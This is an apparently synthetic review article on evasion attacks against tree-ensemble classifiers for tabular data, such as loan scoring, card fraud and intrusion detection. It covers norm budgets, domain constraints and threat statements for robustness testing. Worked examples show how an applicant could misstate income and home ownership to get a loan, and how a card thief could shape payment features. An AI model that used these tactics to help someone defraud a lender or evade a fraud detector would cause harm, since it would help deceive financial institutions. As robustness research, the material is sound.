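# Domain constraints and realistic threat models for evading tree models on tabular data

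## How a tree model scores a record and what an evasion attack is

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that adds or averages the outputs of many decision trees. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees are the two common kinds. Organisations use them on tabular data, meaning records with a fixed set of named fields, to decide loan applications, flag card fraud and detect intrusions into computer networks. These decisions give some people a reason to tamper with the records. In an evasion attack, someone changes an input to an already trained model so that it gives the decision the attacker wants.

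Much of the research on evasion developed around image classifiers, where a tester can change every pixel slightly and still have an image. Fields in a table cannot all be changed so freely. A payment amount must stay positive, and a borrower can restate their income but cannot edit a credit bureau's records, as Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *FraudBench*. A realistic test must therefore specify which fields the attacker can change, what each change costs, and which domain constraints (rules that every real record obeys) the altered record must still satisfy.

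Tree models matter here because the institutions that face such attackers still rely on them. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that gradient boosting made up 32% of reported AI uses, compared with 10% for transformers, the next most common type. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, report that 13 banks in workshops with European supervisors mainly used tree-based models for both credit scoring and fraud detection, but warn against generalising from so small a sample. In intrusion detection, where a record typically summarises one network connection, or flow, Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, calls tree ensembles the strongest and most widely used option. On four intrusion datasets, *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics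 for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that trees beat the best neural model by only 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points of F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms.

### From a record to a score

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests called splits. Each split compares one feature (a field of the record) with a fixed threshold. For example, a split might test whether income is below 50,000. The answer sends the record down one of two branches, which leads to either another split or a leaf. Each leaf holds a number, the leaf value, which is the tree's output for any record that reaches it. Some trees combine several features in a single split, but Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, leave these out because they take a lot of computation to build and ensembles rarely contain them.

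Training picks the splits greedily. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a common algorithm that tries every feature with every possible threshold at each node and keeps the pair that best separates the classes or most reduces the error. The algorithm then repeats the search in both branches until no split helps or the tree reaches a set depth.

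The two kinds of ensemble differ in how they grow and combine the trees. A random forest grows its trees independently, each on a random sample of the training records and with a random subset of features on offer at each split, and averages their outputs. Boosting grows trees one after another, each fitted to reduce the error that the earlier ones leave, and adds the outputs. Chen and colleagues write both as one formula for K trees:

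score(x) = a × (sum over the K trees of the leaf value that record x reaches)

with a = 1/K for a random forest and a = 1 for boosted trees.

A cut-off turns the score into a decision. Kantchelian and colleagues set it at zero. This loses no generality, because subtracting 0.5 from every leaf value lets a forest that averages probabilities and cuts at 0.5 make the same decisions with a cut-off of zero. In practice, the cut-off often depends on how many false alarms the staff can handle. Zaro set it for each intrusion detector so that about 1% of harmless flows would raise an alert.

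### A loan application and three trees

For example, a lender might use a boosted model with three trees and reject any applicant whose score is above 0, so a high score marks a bad risk. One applicant asks to borrow 14,000 over 36 months at 1% a month. She has one past default and an income of 48,000, and she rents her home.

The model uses the monthly instalment, which follows from the terms of the loan. For an amount A, a monthly rate r and n months,

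instalment = A × r × (1 + r)ⁿ / ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1).

Here (1.01)³⁶ is about 1.43077, so the instalment is 14,000 × 0.01 × 1.43077 / 0.43077 = 465.00. Zeng and colleagues apply the same formula to the public loan records of Lending Club, an American lender.

| Tree | Splits and leaf values | What the applicant's record holds | Leaf value reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instalment below 400: −0.4; otherwise: +0.5 | Instalment 465.00 | +0.5 |
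| 2 | Past defaults below 0.5: −0.3; otherwise: +0.6 | 1 past default | +0.6 |
| 3 | Income below 50,000: +0.3; otherwise, home ownership "own": −0.5, any other value: −0.1 | Income 48,000 | +0.3 |

The score is 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.3 = +1.4, and the lender rejects her. This is the highest score the model can give. Her home ownership did not affect the score, because Tree 3 tests it only for applicants with an income of 50,000 or more. If the lender had averaged the three trees, as a random forest does, the score would have been about +0.47 and the decision would have been the same.

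### Feature types and one-hot encoding

The applicant's record contains several types of feature. Income and instalment are numeric and can take any value within a range, to the penny. The number of past defaults is an integer. Home ownership is categorical because its values are names without an order. Ordinal features, such as a credit grade from A to G, have levels with an order but no fixed distance between them. Data teams often code those grades as 1 to 7, which works well for a tree because a split uses only the order.

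Some software can split on a category directly, but many pipelines use one-hot encoding, which replaces the category with a 0/1 column for each possible value. Exactly one of these columns equals 1. If home ownership can be "own", "mortgage" or "rent", the applicant's "rent" becomes (0, 0, 1), and the test for "own" in Tree 3 becomes a test of whether the first column is below 0.5. Kantchelian and colleagues note that tree-building software generally sets the threshold for such columns at 0.5, although any number strictly between 0 and 1 would separate the same records. Tree 2 also uses a threshold of 0.5, and because defaults are counted in whole numbers, "below 0.5" means no defaults.

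Encoding can make a table much wider. In Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, preprocessing turns the 63 raw fields of the Lending Club data into 188 columns, and the 11 fields of a simulated card-fraud dataset into 75. A field's type is also partly the modeller's choice. Zeng and colleagues one-hot encode the loan term, although it is a number of months, presumably because the lender offers only a few terms.

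The columns that encode one categorical feature depend on each other. An attack that treats them as ordinary numbers can produce a payment card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard. Zeng and colleagues give this as an example of a record no bank would receive.

### Why a tree ensemble has no useful gradient

The standard attacks on neural networks use the gradient, the list of rates at which the score changes as each feature changes. The attacker computes the gradient, changes the record slightly in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats.

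This procedure fails on a tree ensemble because the score has no useful gradient. Tree 1 returns +0.5 for every instalment from 400 upward, so changing the applicant's instalment from 465 to 466 does not change the tree's output. The derivative of her score with respect to the instalment is therefore zero. At exactly 400, the output of Tree 1 jumps by 0.9, so the derivative does not exist there. Estimating the gradient by comparing the scores of two nearby instalments also fails, because the scores are nearly always the same and the estimated slope is zero.

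*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) describes the geometry behind this. The splits on the way to a leaf confine each feature to an interval, so the records that reach that leaf fill a box. Every record reaches one leaf in each tree, and the overlap of those leaves' boxes is also a box, within which the model's total score is constant. The loan model has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 such boxes. K trees with N leaves each have Nᴷ combinations of leaves, but in most real models many of these are contradictory (for example, they require an income both below 30,000 and above 50,000), so no record can reach them.

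The gradients in "gradient boosting" are derivatives of the training loss with respect to the model's prediction, and the training algorithm uses them to fit the next tree. They do not provide a derivative of the finished score with respect to income or any other input.

A tree model's lack of a gradient protects it only against attackers who need one. Some designers count this as a defence. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026) adds two kinds of boosted trees to an intrusion detector partly because gradient-based attack directions against them are largely uninformative. Kantchelian and colleagues attacked trees with methods that don't need gradients, and on a handwritten-digit task they found tree ensembles consistently easier to evade than every other model they compared, including a neural network. Digits have none of the constraints of a loan record, so the ranking may not carry over to lending, but it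 does refute the idea that a step-shaped score is safe in itself. An attacker can also run gradient descent on a smoothed version of the trees, as *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* (2022) does.

A gradient attack that cannot change the record leaves the model's accuracy untouched, so a tester can mistake the result for perfect robustness. Zeng and colleagues ran into this problem with XGBoost, a widely used boosting library. They treated its gradient-attack results as runs in which the attack had changed nothing, and judged the tree model mainly by attacks that need no gradient.

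### What the attacker can see

How an attacker finds an evasion depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker knows the structure, thresholds and leaf values of every tree, and can compute the score of any record. An attacker with this access to the loan model would know that Tree 1 splits at 400. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit records and observe the model's output.

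An attacker can learn more from a system that returns its score than from one that returns only its decision. If the lender's system returned the score, the applicant would see +1.4 and could notice any change that lowered it to +0.5. If it returned only the decision, she would see "rejected" both times and would not know that the change had helped. Attacks that use the score are called score-based, and attacks that use only the decision are called decision-based or label-only.

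Zaro attacked the same intrusion detectors with several levels of access. One search used only the model's scores. It visited the features in random order, tried a fixed step up or down, and kept the step whenever the model's attack score fell. A second search, which requires white-box access, read the thresholds from the trees and tried values just on either side of them. A third approach trained a separate neural network as a stand-in, computed gradients on it, and sent the resulting records to the trees. Such transfer attacks need no access to the target during the search, but they work only if the two models make similar mistakes.

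An attacker with less access to the model usually needs more queries. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, two label-only attacks made between 100 and 632 model queries per step of the search, while their own white-box method needed the equivalent of about one. A lender would probably notice an applicant who applied 600 times, but few outsiders will ever have a copy of the lender's model. Kantchelian and colleagues put no limit on what the attacker knows because they wanted to measure the model's worst-case weakness. A white-box test measures this, but it can greatly overstate what a real applicant could achieve.

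### Measuring the size of a change

Almost any model will change its decision if the record changes enough, so an attack needs some measure of how far it has moved. Kantchelian and colleagues state the task as an optimisation problem. Given a record x, a classifier c and a distance d, find the record x′ that

minimises d(x, x′) subject to c(x′) ≠ c(x).

For the rejected applicant, the condition c(x′) ≠ c(x) means a score of 0 or less.

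Distance is usually measured with an L-p norm. The table below lists the four norms relevant here and calculates each for two example changes. The first changes the instalment by 3 and the income by 4. The second switches home ownership from "rent" to "own", which after one-hot encoding changes one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1.

| Norm | Definition | Instalment by 3, income by 4 | "Rent" to "own" |
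|---|---|---|---|
| L-0 | Number of features that differ | 2 | 2 |
| L-1 | Sum of the absolute differences | 7 | 2 |
| L-2 | Square root of the sum of squared differences | 5 | 1.41 |
| L-infinity | Largest single absolute difference | 4 | 1 |

The norm an attack minimises affects how many features it changes and by how much. L-0 favours changing very few features, however large the changes are. L-1 also favours few features but takes the size of each change into account. L-2 tends to spread small changes over more features. L-infinity spreads changes the most, because once one feature has moved by some amount, all the others can move by as much without increasing the norm. On 0/1 columns, L-infinity is almost uninformative because it equals 1 whether one column flips or fifty do.

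Many tests fix the distance in advance instead of minimising it. They let the attacker choose any point within that L-p distance of the original record, a region called a norm ball, and count how often the decision changes. Zaro and Zeng and colleagues both use L-infinity balls, after rescaling the numeric features so that incomes and counts have comparable spreads. Without rescaling, a difference of 1 in income is treated as equal to one more default. Even with rescaling, the distance need not match how difficult or expensive the change would be for the applicant.

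## Why distance is a poor budget for tabular records

Min-max scaling is a common way to rescale numeric features to values between 0 and 1. It subtracts a feature's lowest value in the data and divides by the feature's range. Suppose the lender's data contain loans from 0 to 40,000, instalments from 0 to 1,600, incomes from 0 to 1,000,000 and past defaults from 0 to 10. An L-infinity radius of 0.1 lets each numeric feature move by up to a tenth of its range.

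### The norm ball around the loan applicant

| Feature | Applicant's value | Scaled value | Values inside the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | 14,000 | 0.35 | 10,000 to 18,000 |
| Instalment | 465 | 0.291 | 305 to 625 |
| Income | 48,000 | 0.048 | 0 to 148,000 |
| Past defaults | 1 | 0.1 | 0 to 2, including fractions |
| Home ownership | "rent" | (0, 0, 1) | No other category |

The L-infinity ball on the scaled features allows the applicant's income to change by 100,000, which is enough to triple it. But it excludes every change of category, because each has a distance of 1, which exceeds the radius.

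An attack that ignores domain constraints can flip the decision with about half of this radius. It lowers the instalment from 465 to 399 and the past defaults from 1 to 0.49. Tree 1 then returns −0.4 and Tree 2 returns −0.3, while Tree 3 still returns +0.3. The score falls from +1.4 to −0.4, so the lender accepts. In scaled units, the instalment moves by 66 / 1,600 = 0.041 and the defaults by 0.51 / 10 = 0.051.

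No applicant could submit this record, because nobody can have 0.49 of a past default and, on these terms, an instalment of 399 corresponds to a loan of about 12,013, not 14,000. The ball also excludes an evasion that might work. The applicant could ask for 12,000, which would lower the instalment to 398.57. If the lender did not verify income or home ownership, she could also state an income of 50,000 and claim to own her home. Her score would then be −0.4 + 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.3.

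A larger radius does not solve this. Tree 3 treats the applicant as an owner once the "own" column reaches 0.5, so the attacker needs a radius of 0.5 to cross that split. At that radius, the applicant's income can also rise to 548,000 and her past defaults to 6. At any smaller radius, no attack can cross a one-hot split, and a tester could mistake this for robustness.

### What a norm assumes about changes

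Rescaling only sets an exchange rate between units, so the problem of comparing them remains. In the lender's data, one past default counts the same as 4,000 of loan or 100,000 of income, because each is a tenth of its feature's range. Nothing in the applicant's situation supports those rates. Chen and colleagues' work on cost-aware trees gives an example from spam filtering, where new domain names are cheaper for a spammer to buy than new servers are to rent. A norm cannot reflect that difference.

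A change of category has no natural size, so its distance depends on the encoding. With one-hot columns, "rent" is as far from "mortgage" as from "own". Coding "own", "mortgage" and "rent" as 1, 2 and 3 instead makes "own" twice as far from "rent" as "mortgage" is. In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) avoided number codes for this reason.

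One-hot encoding can also prevent an L-infinity attack from changing a record's category. The experiments covered two linear models and a neural network, with a radius of 0.3 for the L-infinity attacks. At that radius, the original category's column can fall only from 1 to 0.7 and the others can rise only from 0 to 0.3, so the original category always has the highest value. On the German Credit dataset, which has 5 numeric and 15 categorical features, these attacks changed an average of 4.3 to 4.4 features per record, which suggests that they left almost all the categories unchanged.

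Norms also treat an increase and a decrease of the same size as equal. Chen and colleagues point out that removing a signature from a piece of malware is easier than adding a Microsoft signature. In their drawing of four data points, one split classifies three correctly even if an attacker can move each point anywhere within an L-infinity ball. The same split gets only two right against an attacker who can raise one feature further than they can lower it, while a split chosen for that attacker's limits gets all four right. Some training methods already accept such limits. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes one, TREANT, in which the user writes rules for each feature and direction and sets the attacker's budget.

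Distance also ignores the links between features. The lender calculates the instalment from the loan amount, so the applicant can lower it to 398.57 only by borrowing 12,000. That moves the loan amount by 0.050 and the instalment by 0.042 in scaled units, for an L-1 distance of 0.092. Changing the instalment alone to 399 is impossible, but its L-1 distance is only 0.041. An attack that minimises L-1 distance will therefore get below 400 by making the impossible change.

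Finally, the attacker may not want to keep the distance small. In image research, a small distance represents a change that people wouldn't notice. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that imperceptibility is ill-defined for tabular data and may be irrelevant. They ask whether it is imperceptible to raise a payment from $200 to $201, or to replace an Android phone with an iPhone. A fraudster who raises the payment to $2,000 and still evades the detector has made an obvious change and profited from it. They would limit the attacker by cost instead.

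### Rescaling the data changes the measured robustness

The choice of scale is especially arbitrary for tree models, because applying any strictly increasing function to both a feature and its thresholds leaves every decision the same. For example, "income below 50,000" and "base-10 logarithm of income below 4.699" select the same applicants. But the distances between those applicants change, so the measured distance from a record to the nearest evasion depends on the preprocessing as well as the trees.

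Whether the loan model is reported as robust can depend on whether the dataset includes a borrower with 10 past defaults. On the scale above, the applicant's nearest evasion is just over 0.05 away, because her past defaults must fall from 1 to just below 0.5 on a range of 10. If the highest number of past defaults in the data were 4, the same fall would measure just over 0.125 and would lie outside the ball. The lowest score she could then reach inside the ball would be +0.1, which is still a rejection. The tester would report that the model is robust for this applicant, although the trees and all their decisions are the same.

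Published radii are hard to compare for the same reason. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) scale every feature to between 0 and 1 and train with radii from 0.05 to 0.3, depending on the dataset. They note that scaling the thresholds along with the data does not affect the model's performance, and that a separate radius for each feature would make scaling unnecessary. Zeng and colleagues use a radius of 0.1 on standardised features, which is a tenth of a standard deviation. If incomes had a standard deviation of 40,000, that radius would allow a change of 4,000, compared with 100,000 under the lender's min-max scaling.

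The measured distance also depends on the norm. If all 188 columns of Zeng and colleagues' processed Lending Club data moved by 0.1, the L-infinity distance would be 0.1 but the L-2 distance would be 0.1 × √188 ≈ 1.37. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a comparison of attacks on tabular models, found a similar gap in practice. On one dataset and neural network, PGD, a gradient attack that stays inside an L-infinity ball, produced records at an L-2 distance of 4.42 from the originals.

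### Attempts to repair the distance

Several researchers have kept the idea of distance but changed how they calculate it. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, start from a loan applicant who enters false information and has to get it past an expert. They assume that the expert looks hardest at the features that matter most, such as income. Their measure multiplies the change in each feature by a weight and then takes the norm:

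d(r) = ‖v ⊙ r‖,

where r lists the changes, v lists the weights and ⊙ multiplies them feature by feature. Each weight is proportional to the strength of the feature's correlation with the outcome in the data. Their attack, LowProFool, follows the gradient of a sum that rewards the wanted decision and penalises weighted distance. After each step, it clips every feature to the range in the data.

LowProFool succeeded on almost 95% of records in three of four credit datasets and on 86% in the fourth. Its changes were on average 1.7 times as large in L-2 distance as those of DeepFool, an attack designed for images, but smaller in weighted distance. Both results are expected from an attack that minimises weighted distance, and they do not show that an expert would miss the changes. The method also dropped unordered categories and treated whole numbers as continuous. It needs a gradient, so it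 cannot attack a tree ensemble directly.

Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, took the approach to boosted trees. Their weights depend on whether reviewers check a feature (h = 1 or 0) and on its importance to the model (v, here from 0 to 1):

weight = αh + β[(1 − h)(1 − v) + hv].

The constants α and β lie between 0 and 1. The extreme cases give these weights:

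| Reviewers check the feature | Importance to the model | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Highest | α + β |
| Yes | None | α |
| No | None | β |
| No | Highest | 0 |

The weights steer the attack towards features that influence the score but nobody checks. Under the formula as written, a change of any size to the most important unchecked feature counts as zero.

Cartella and colleagues attacked 82 applications from the German Credit data that an XGBoost model had correctly marked as risky. They ran three attacks with and without weights that penalize changes to the fields a reviewer would check, and assumed which 10 of the 20 fields those were. All three attacks flipped every decision, with or without the weights. For one attack, the weights reduced the number of changes to checked fields from 592 to 214 across the 82 applications, a drop of 64%. For the other two, the drop was only about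 16%. The weights did not protect fields that applicants cannot edit, such as age and credit history. The three attacks changed such fields 63, 159 and 37 times, until the researchers explicitly locked them.

Other measures are designed to put numbers and categories on one scale. Gower distance divides each numeric difference by the feature's range, counts each change of category as 1, and averages the results over all features, so every distance falls between 0 and 1. Over the five features in the norm-ball table, switching from "rent" to "own" gives a distance of 1 / 5 = 0.2, the same as an income change of 1,000,000. The impossible record with 0.49 defaults is 0.018 from the original. The record in which the applicant borrows 12,000 and misstates her income and home ownership is 0.22 away, about twelve times as far, although she could submit it.

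*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) combines two distances in a testing tool, AURORA. It uses Euclidean (L-2) distance for scaled numeric features and Hamming distance for categories. Hamming distance counts the columns that differ, so switching category adds 2. AURORA gives less weight to a successful attack if its distance exceeds a threshold of 2 for each categorical feature plus the absolute median of each numeric feature. The loan data has one categorical feature, so its threshold is at least 2. The record with 0.49 defaults is 0.066 away from the original and would keep its full weight. AURORA's constrained attacks round whole-number features, which would turn 0.49 defaults into 0 but would not make the instalment match the loan.

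Mahalanobis distance, one of the measures He and colleagues include, partly answers two of the objections. It adjusts for each feature's spread, so min-max scaling and standardising give the same result, though taking logarithms would still change it. It also adjusts for correlations between features. Since larger loans usually have larger instalments, a large loan with a tiny instalment would be far from the original. *Towards Generating Adversarial Examples on Mixed-type Data* (2022) extends this distance to records that include categories. But correlations only approximate the lender's exact formula, so a record with a slightly wrong instalment can be close to the original and still be impossible.

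None of these distances accounts for which changes the attacker can make or how much money or effort they take. They are also harder to use than a plain norm. *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark for neural networks on tabular data, lets users supply any distance function for its search-based attack and for checking the results. But for its gradient attack, each distance needs a new procedure for bringing records back within the limit.

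### What a norm is still good for

A norm is practical because a tester can apply it without knowing what a forged payslip costs, and Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that defenders find attackers' costs hard to estimate. But they argue that choosing a radius also takes knowledge of the domain. Choosing a radius of 0.1 for the loan applicant, for example, means judging that 100,000 of extra income is a small change.

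Studies that use the same norm and preprocessing can also be compared with each other. In *TabAttackBench*, He, Ouyang and colleagues ran five attacks on four kinds of model and 11 datasets. They found that L-infinity attacks succeeded more often, while L-2 attacks made more realistic changes. Their datasets include particle physics and wine quality, where an attacker's costs would mean little.

L-infinity also suits trees because its norm ball is a box, like the regions in which a tree's output is constant. Chen, Zhang and colleagues can work out which training records an attacker could push across a split by looking only at one feature and an interval around the split's threshold.

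A norm ball can also support a guarantee. If an exact attack, which finds the nearest evasion or proves that none exists, finds none inside a ball, then no valid record in that ball evades the model. The guarantee does not cover valid records outside the ball, such as the one in which the applicant claims to own her home.

### Whether reviewers would notice

The remaining argument for distance is that people sometimes look at the records. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) argue that imperceptibility still matters in critical systems where staff can stop an attack by checking cases manually, and they cite earlier research with a major bank. Kireev and colleagues do not deny that detection matters to an attacker, but they would subtract that risk from the expected gain. On that view, an odd-looking record is a problem for the attacker only to the extent that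 somebody is likely to catch it.

Neither side has a tested measure of what reviewers catch. Simonetto and colleagues note that nobody had checked the proposed measures of imperceptibility against human judgement or compared them with each other. They chose L-2, with a radius of 0.5, because it was the most established norm. *TabAttackBench* presents an altered German Credit record as a minor and realistic change, although the loan grows from 2,384 to 4,606 marks, the term lengthens from 24 to 31.3 months, and the borrower's age drops from 64 to 58.6. A loan officer with the original application at hand would notice all three changes.

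How plausible an altered record must look also depends on whether staff will see it. Zeng and colleagues consider it uneconomic to review every card transaction by hand, and fraud teams often inspect only those that a model scores as risky. Cartella and colleagues submitted 44 altered fraudulent transactions to a fraud-detection system in live use. The system accepted six automatically, so no reviewer saw them. In a system like this, an attacker avoids review by lowering the risk score. Loan applicants have much more reason to keep their records plausible if the lender's staff read every application before approving it.

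## Stating what the attacker controls, knows and can try

A threat statement describes the attacker that a test simulates. The tester writes it before running any attack, because an altered record counts as an evasion only if this attacker could have produced and submitted it. The statement has six entries.

| Entry | What the tester decides | Example: the loan applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Which wrong decision the attacker wants | Acceptance instead of rejection (a score of 0 or less) |
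| Starting record | Where the attacker begins | Her truthful application, which scores +1.4 |
| Actions | What the attacker can do to the real application | Borrow less, choose a longer term, overstate her income, claim to own her home |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the model, its features and its training data | The questions on the form, but not the trees |
| Attempts | How many records the attacker can submit | Two applications |
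| Feedback | What the attacker learns from each attempt, and when | "Accepted" or "rejected", a few days later |

An attacker usually wants to cause only one kind of misclassification. A card thief wants the bank to pass a fraudulent payment as legitimate and gains nothing if it blocks an honest one. Kireev and colleagues therefore specify both the attacker's starting class and the target class. In *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues attacked only risky loans, botnet traffic and phishing addresses. They also left out records that the model already misclassified, since those need no attack.

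### Real objects and feature vectors

The attacker changes a real object, such as a loan application, a payment or a stream of network packets. From that object, the organisation then computes a feature vector, the row of numbers that the model scores. Researchers call the set of possible objects the problem space and the set of possible vectors the feature space.

*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between feature space and problem space with the duration of a network flow. A tester working in feature space raises the number, while an attacker working in problem space has to reprogram the malware to add delays so that the monitoring software records a longer flow. To edit the number directly, the attacker would have to take over the part of the detector that computes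 it. Anyone with that much control has more direct ways to reach their goal than evasion.

One action usually changes several features. Suppose a thief plans to spend 900 at 14:00 with a stolen card. The owner made three payments totalling 300 in the previous 24 hours, the last at 10:00. If the thief first made an extra payment of 20 at 13:30, the features of the 900 payment would change as follows.

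| Feature of the 900 payment | Without the extra payment | With the extra payment |
|---|---|---|
| Payments in the last 24 hours | 4 | 5 |
| Total spent in the last 24 hours | 1,200 | 1,220 |
| Average payment in the last 24 hours | 300 | 244 |
| Minutes since the previous payment | 240 | 30 |
| Amount divided by average payment | 3.0 | 3.7 |

The thief can't enter a value in any of these fields, but the extra payment changes all five at once. A thief who wanted only a lower average would also have to accept a higher count, a shorter gap and a payment that stands out more from the average. A detector that treats rapid spending as suspicious might then give the 900 payment a higher fraud score than it would without the extra payment.

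Melo, Romano and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, describe such side effects in a card-fraud detector with about 250 engineered features, which the bank or its supplier computes from raw payment data. Delaying a payment changes which earlier payments fall inside the 24-hour window. Switching to another stolen card resets the count to 1. If an attack edits the count directly, say from 5 to 12, the tester must work out which other payments would have to move into the window, and moving them would change still more features.

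A tester therefore has to recompute the features after every action. Sums are easy to update: in Melo and colleagues' example, lowering the current payment from 100 to 50 takes the last hour's total from 1,200 to 1,150. Shifts in time are harder. Exact recomputation was too slow to repeat throughout training, so Melo and colleagues estimated the new values. For large groups of payments, such as a merchant's sales over a month, they looked up the average value at the new time. For small groups, they trained regression models. They removed the features that were poorly estimated from the detector after checking that its performance did not drop significantly.

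### Conditions on a change to the real object

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give a general statement of this problem. It covers many kinds of object, including images, text and software, and they use it to design an attack on Android malware detectors. Let z be the original object, φ the computation that turns an object into features, and T the attacker's sequence of actions. The altered features are then

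φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where x is the original feature vector, δ is the change the attacker was aiming for, and η is the side effects. If the loan applicant wants a lower instalment and asks for 12,000, δ is a fall of 66.43 in the instalment and η is a fall of 2,000 in the loan amount. Side effects can help or hurt the attacker, who often cannot predict which.

The actions must meet four conditions:

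- The attacker is able to carry them out.
- The altered object still does its job. Malware must still run, and a payment with a stolen card must still buy something the thief can use or sell.
- The object looks plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The change survives any automatic processing that happens before the model runs. If a bank standardises addresses, for example, it will undo a trick that depends on spelling.

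Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if some feature vector that satisfies the feature constraints evades the model. A tester who proves that no such vector exists has therefore also ruled out evasion by any real application or payment, provided that the constraints in the test are no stricter than the real ones.

Finding a vector that evades the model and satisfies the constraints is enough to show a feasible attack only if the attacker can produce any vector the constraints allow. Someone editing an image comes close because they can set each pixel separately, but a card thief has less control. If the card's owner has already made three payments that day, a record with no earlier payments breaks no arithmetic rule, but the thief cannot undo those payments. They would have to wait a day or use another card.

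Researchers disagree about whether the object must still do its job. Many definitions of an adversarial example require the true class to stay the same, so that the model's new decision is a mistake. Kireev and colleagues drop this requirement for tabular data, arguing that any valid record that gets the attacker what they want within their budget is a threat. The choice makes little difference for card fraud, because the payment is fraudulent whatever its amount. It matters more in lending. An applicant who really borrows 12,000 instead of 14,000 has less to repay, so accepting her may be the right decision. If she invents a higher income, her ability to repay doesn't change. A lender would want to count these two cases separately.

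### A borrower, a card thief and a botnet operator

A tester can program the list of actions after sorting the features by whether the attacker controls them directly, controls them indirectly or cannot change them.

| Attacker | Controlled | Indirectly controlled | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower | Loan amount, term, purpose, stated income | Instalment, ratio of instalment to income | Credit-bureau records such as past defaults |
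| Card thief | Amount, time, device, email domain, apparent location | 24-hour count and total, average payment, time since the last payment | The bank's internal risk scores |
| Botnet operator | Size and timing of the packets their machines send | Flow duration, average packet size, total bytes sent | Size and timing of the packets the other end sends |

The borrower's row follows Zeng and colleagues, who let borrowers influence the fields they report themselves but not bureau records or the lender's internal features. Simonetto and colleagues (2023) made a similar distinction in the Lending Club data, which they reduced to 47 input features. They treated the 19 features under the lender's control as immutable.

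Whether an attacker controls a feature depends partly on what the organisation checks. The loan applicant can't change her past default, so Tree 2 always adds +0.6 to her score. If the lender offers a 48-month term, she can still borrow the full 14,000 and bring the instalment down to 368.67, which makes Tree 1 return −0.4. If she also claims an income of 50,000 and says she owns her home, Tree 3 returns −0.5, and her total score of −0.3 gets her the loan. If the lender verifies home ownership, the lowest score she can reach is +0.1. If it verifies income instead, the lowest is +0.5. Either check alone makes evasion impossible for this applicant, without any change to the model.

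The card thief's row has a similar complication. Zeng and colleagues treat opaque internal risk features as ones the attacker can't change. But if a bank computes an internal score partly from the device, switching to a new device will also change the score. A test that changes the device but holds the score constant would then produce a combination of values the bank would never see. The tester has to find out how the bank computes the score before marking it as fixed.

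How much of the traffic a botnet operator controls depends largely on who owns the machine at the other end. If both machines belong to the botnet, the operator controls both sides of the exchange. If the other machine belongs to a stranger, the operator cannot set the size of its packets, though requesting a larger file may increase the number of bytes it sends. In the botnet data that Simonetto and colleagues used, 432 of the 756 features are mutable, and their attacker can add connections but not remove them.

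### Carrying the mask to one-hot columns

A mutability mask is a list with a 1 for each feature the attacker can change and a 0 for each one they cannot. Zeng and colleagues multiply each proposed change by this mask, so changes to immutable features become zero. They write the mask for the raw fields and copy each field's entry to all the columns that encoding creates from that field.

In the loan example, the raw mask for loan amount, instalment, income, past defaults and home ownership is (1, 0, 1, 0, 1). One-hot encoding splits home ownership into three columns, so the mask becomes (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1). If the lender verifies home ownership, the last three entries become 0. The three columns must have the same entry. If only the "own" column were mutable, an attack could set it to 1 but could not set "rent" to 0, so a tenant would be recorded as both an owner and a tenant.

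The 0 for the instalment stops the attack from setting it directly, but the test still has to recalculate the instalment from the loan amount, interest rate and term after every change, as Zeng and colleagues do. Otherwise, every record with a new loan amount would be invalid. A mask of zeros and ones also cannot express a one-way limit, such as the botnet operator's ability to add connections but not remove them. To express such a limit, the tester needs a lower and an upper bound on each change, which Pierazzi and colleagues' framework allows.

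A mask can greatly weaken an attack. Zeng and colleagues added one to an attack that targeted a neural network and already repaired some broken rules. On IEEE-CIS, a dataset of online card payments, the average number of valid evasions fell from 93.7 to 4.3 because the attacker lost access to many of the features the model relied on.

On the Lending Club data, the number of valid evasions rose from 2,071 without the mask to 2,832 with it. The attack flipped roughly 2,830 decisions either way, but without the mask about 27% of the flipped records broke a rule, probably because the attack also changed lender and bureau fields, which have rules of their own. With the mask, those fields kept their original, consistent values, and every evasion was valid.

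### What the attacker has to know

Simonetto and colleagues tested how much an attacker's knowledge matters by attacking three types of neural network on loan, phishing and botnet data in ten scenarios. Each scenario combined one of five levels of access with one of two levels of domain knowledge. The attacker either knew or did not know which features are immutable, what limits each feature has and how features relate to each other.

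| Level | Access to the model | Data the attacker has |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full | Full training set |
| B | Queries only | Full training set |
| C | None | Full training set |
| D | None | 10% of the training set |
| E | None | Other records from the same distribution |

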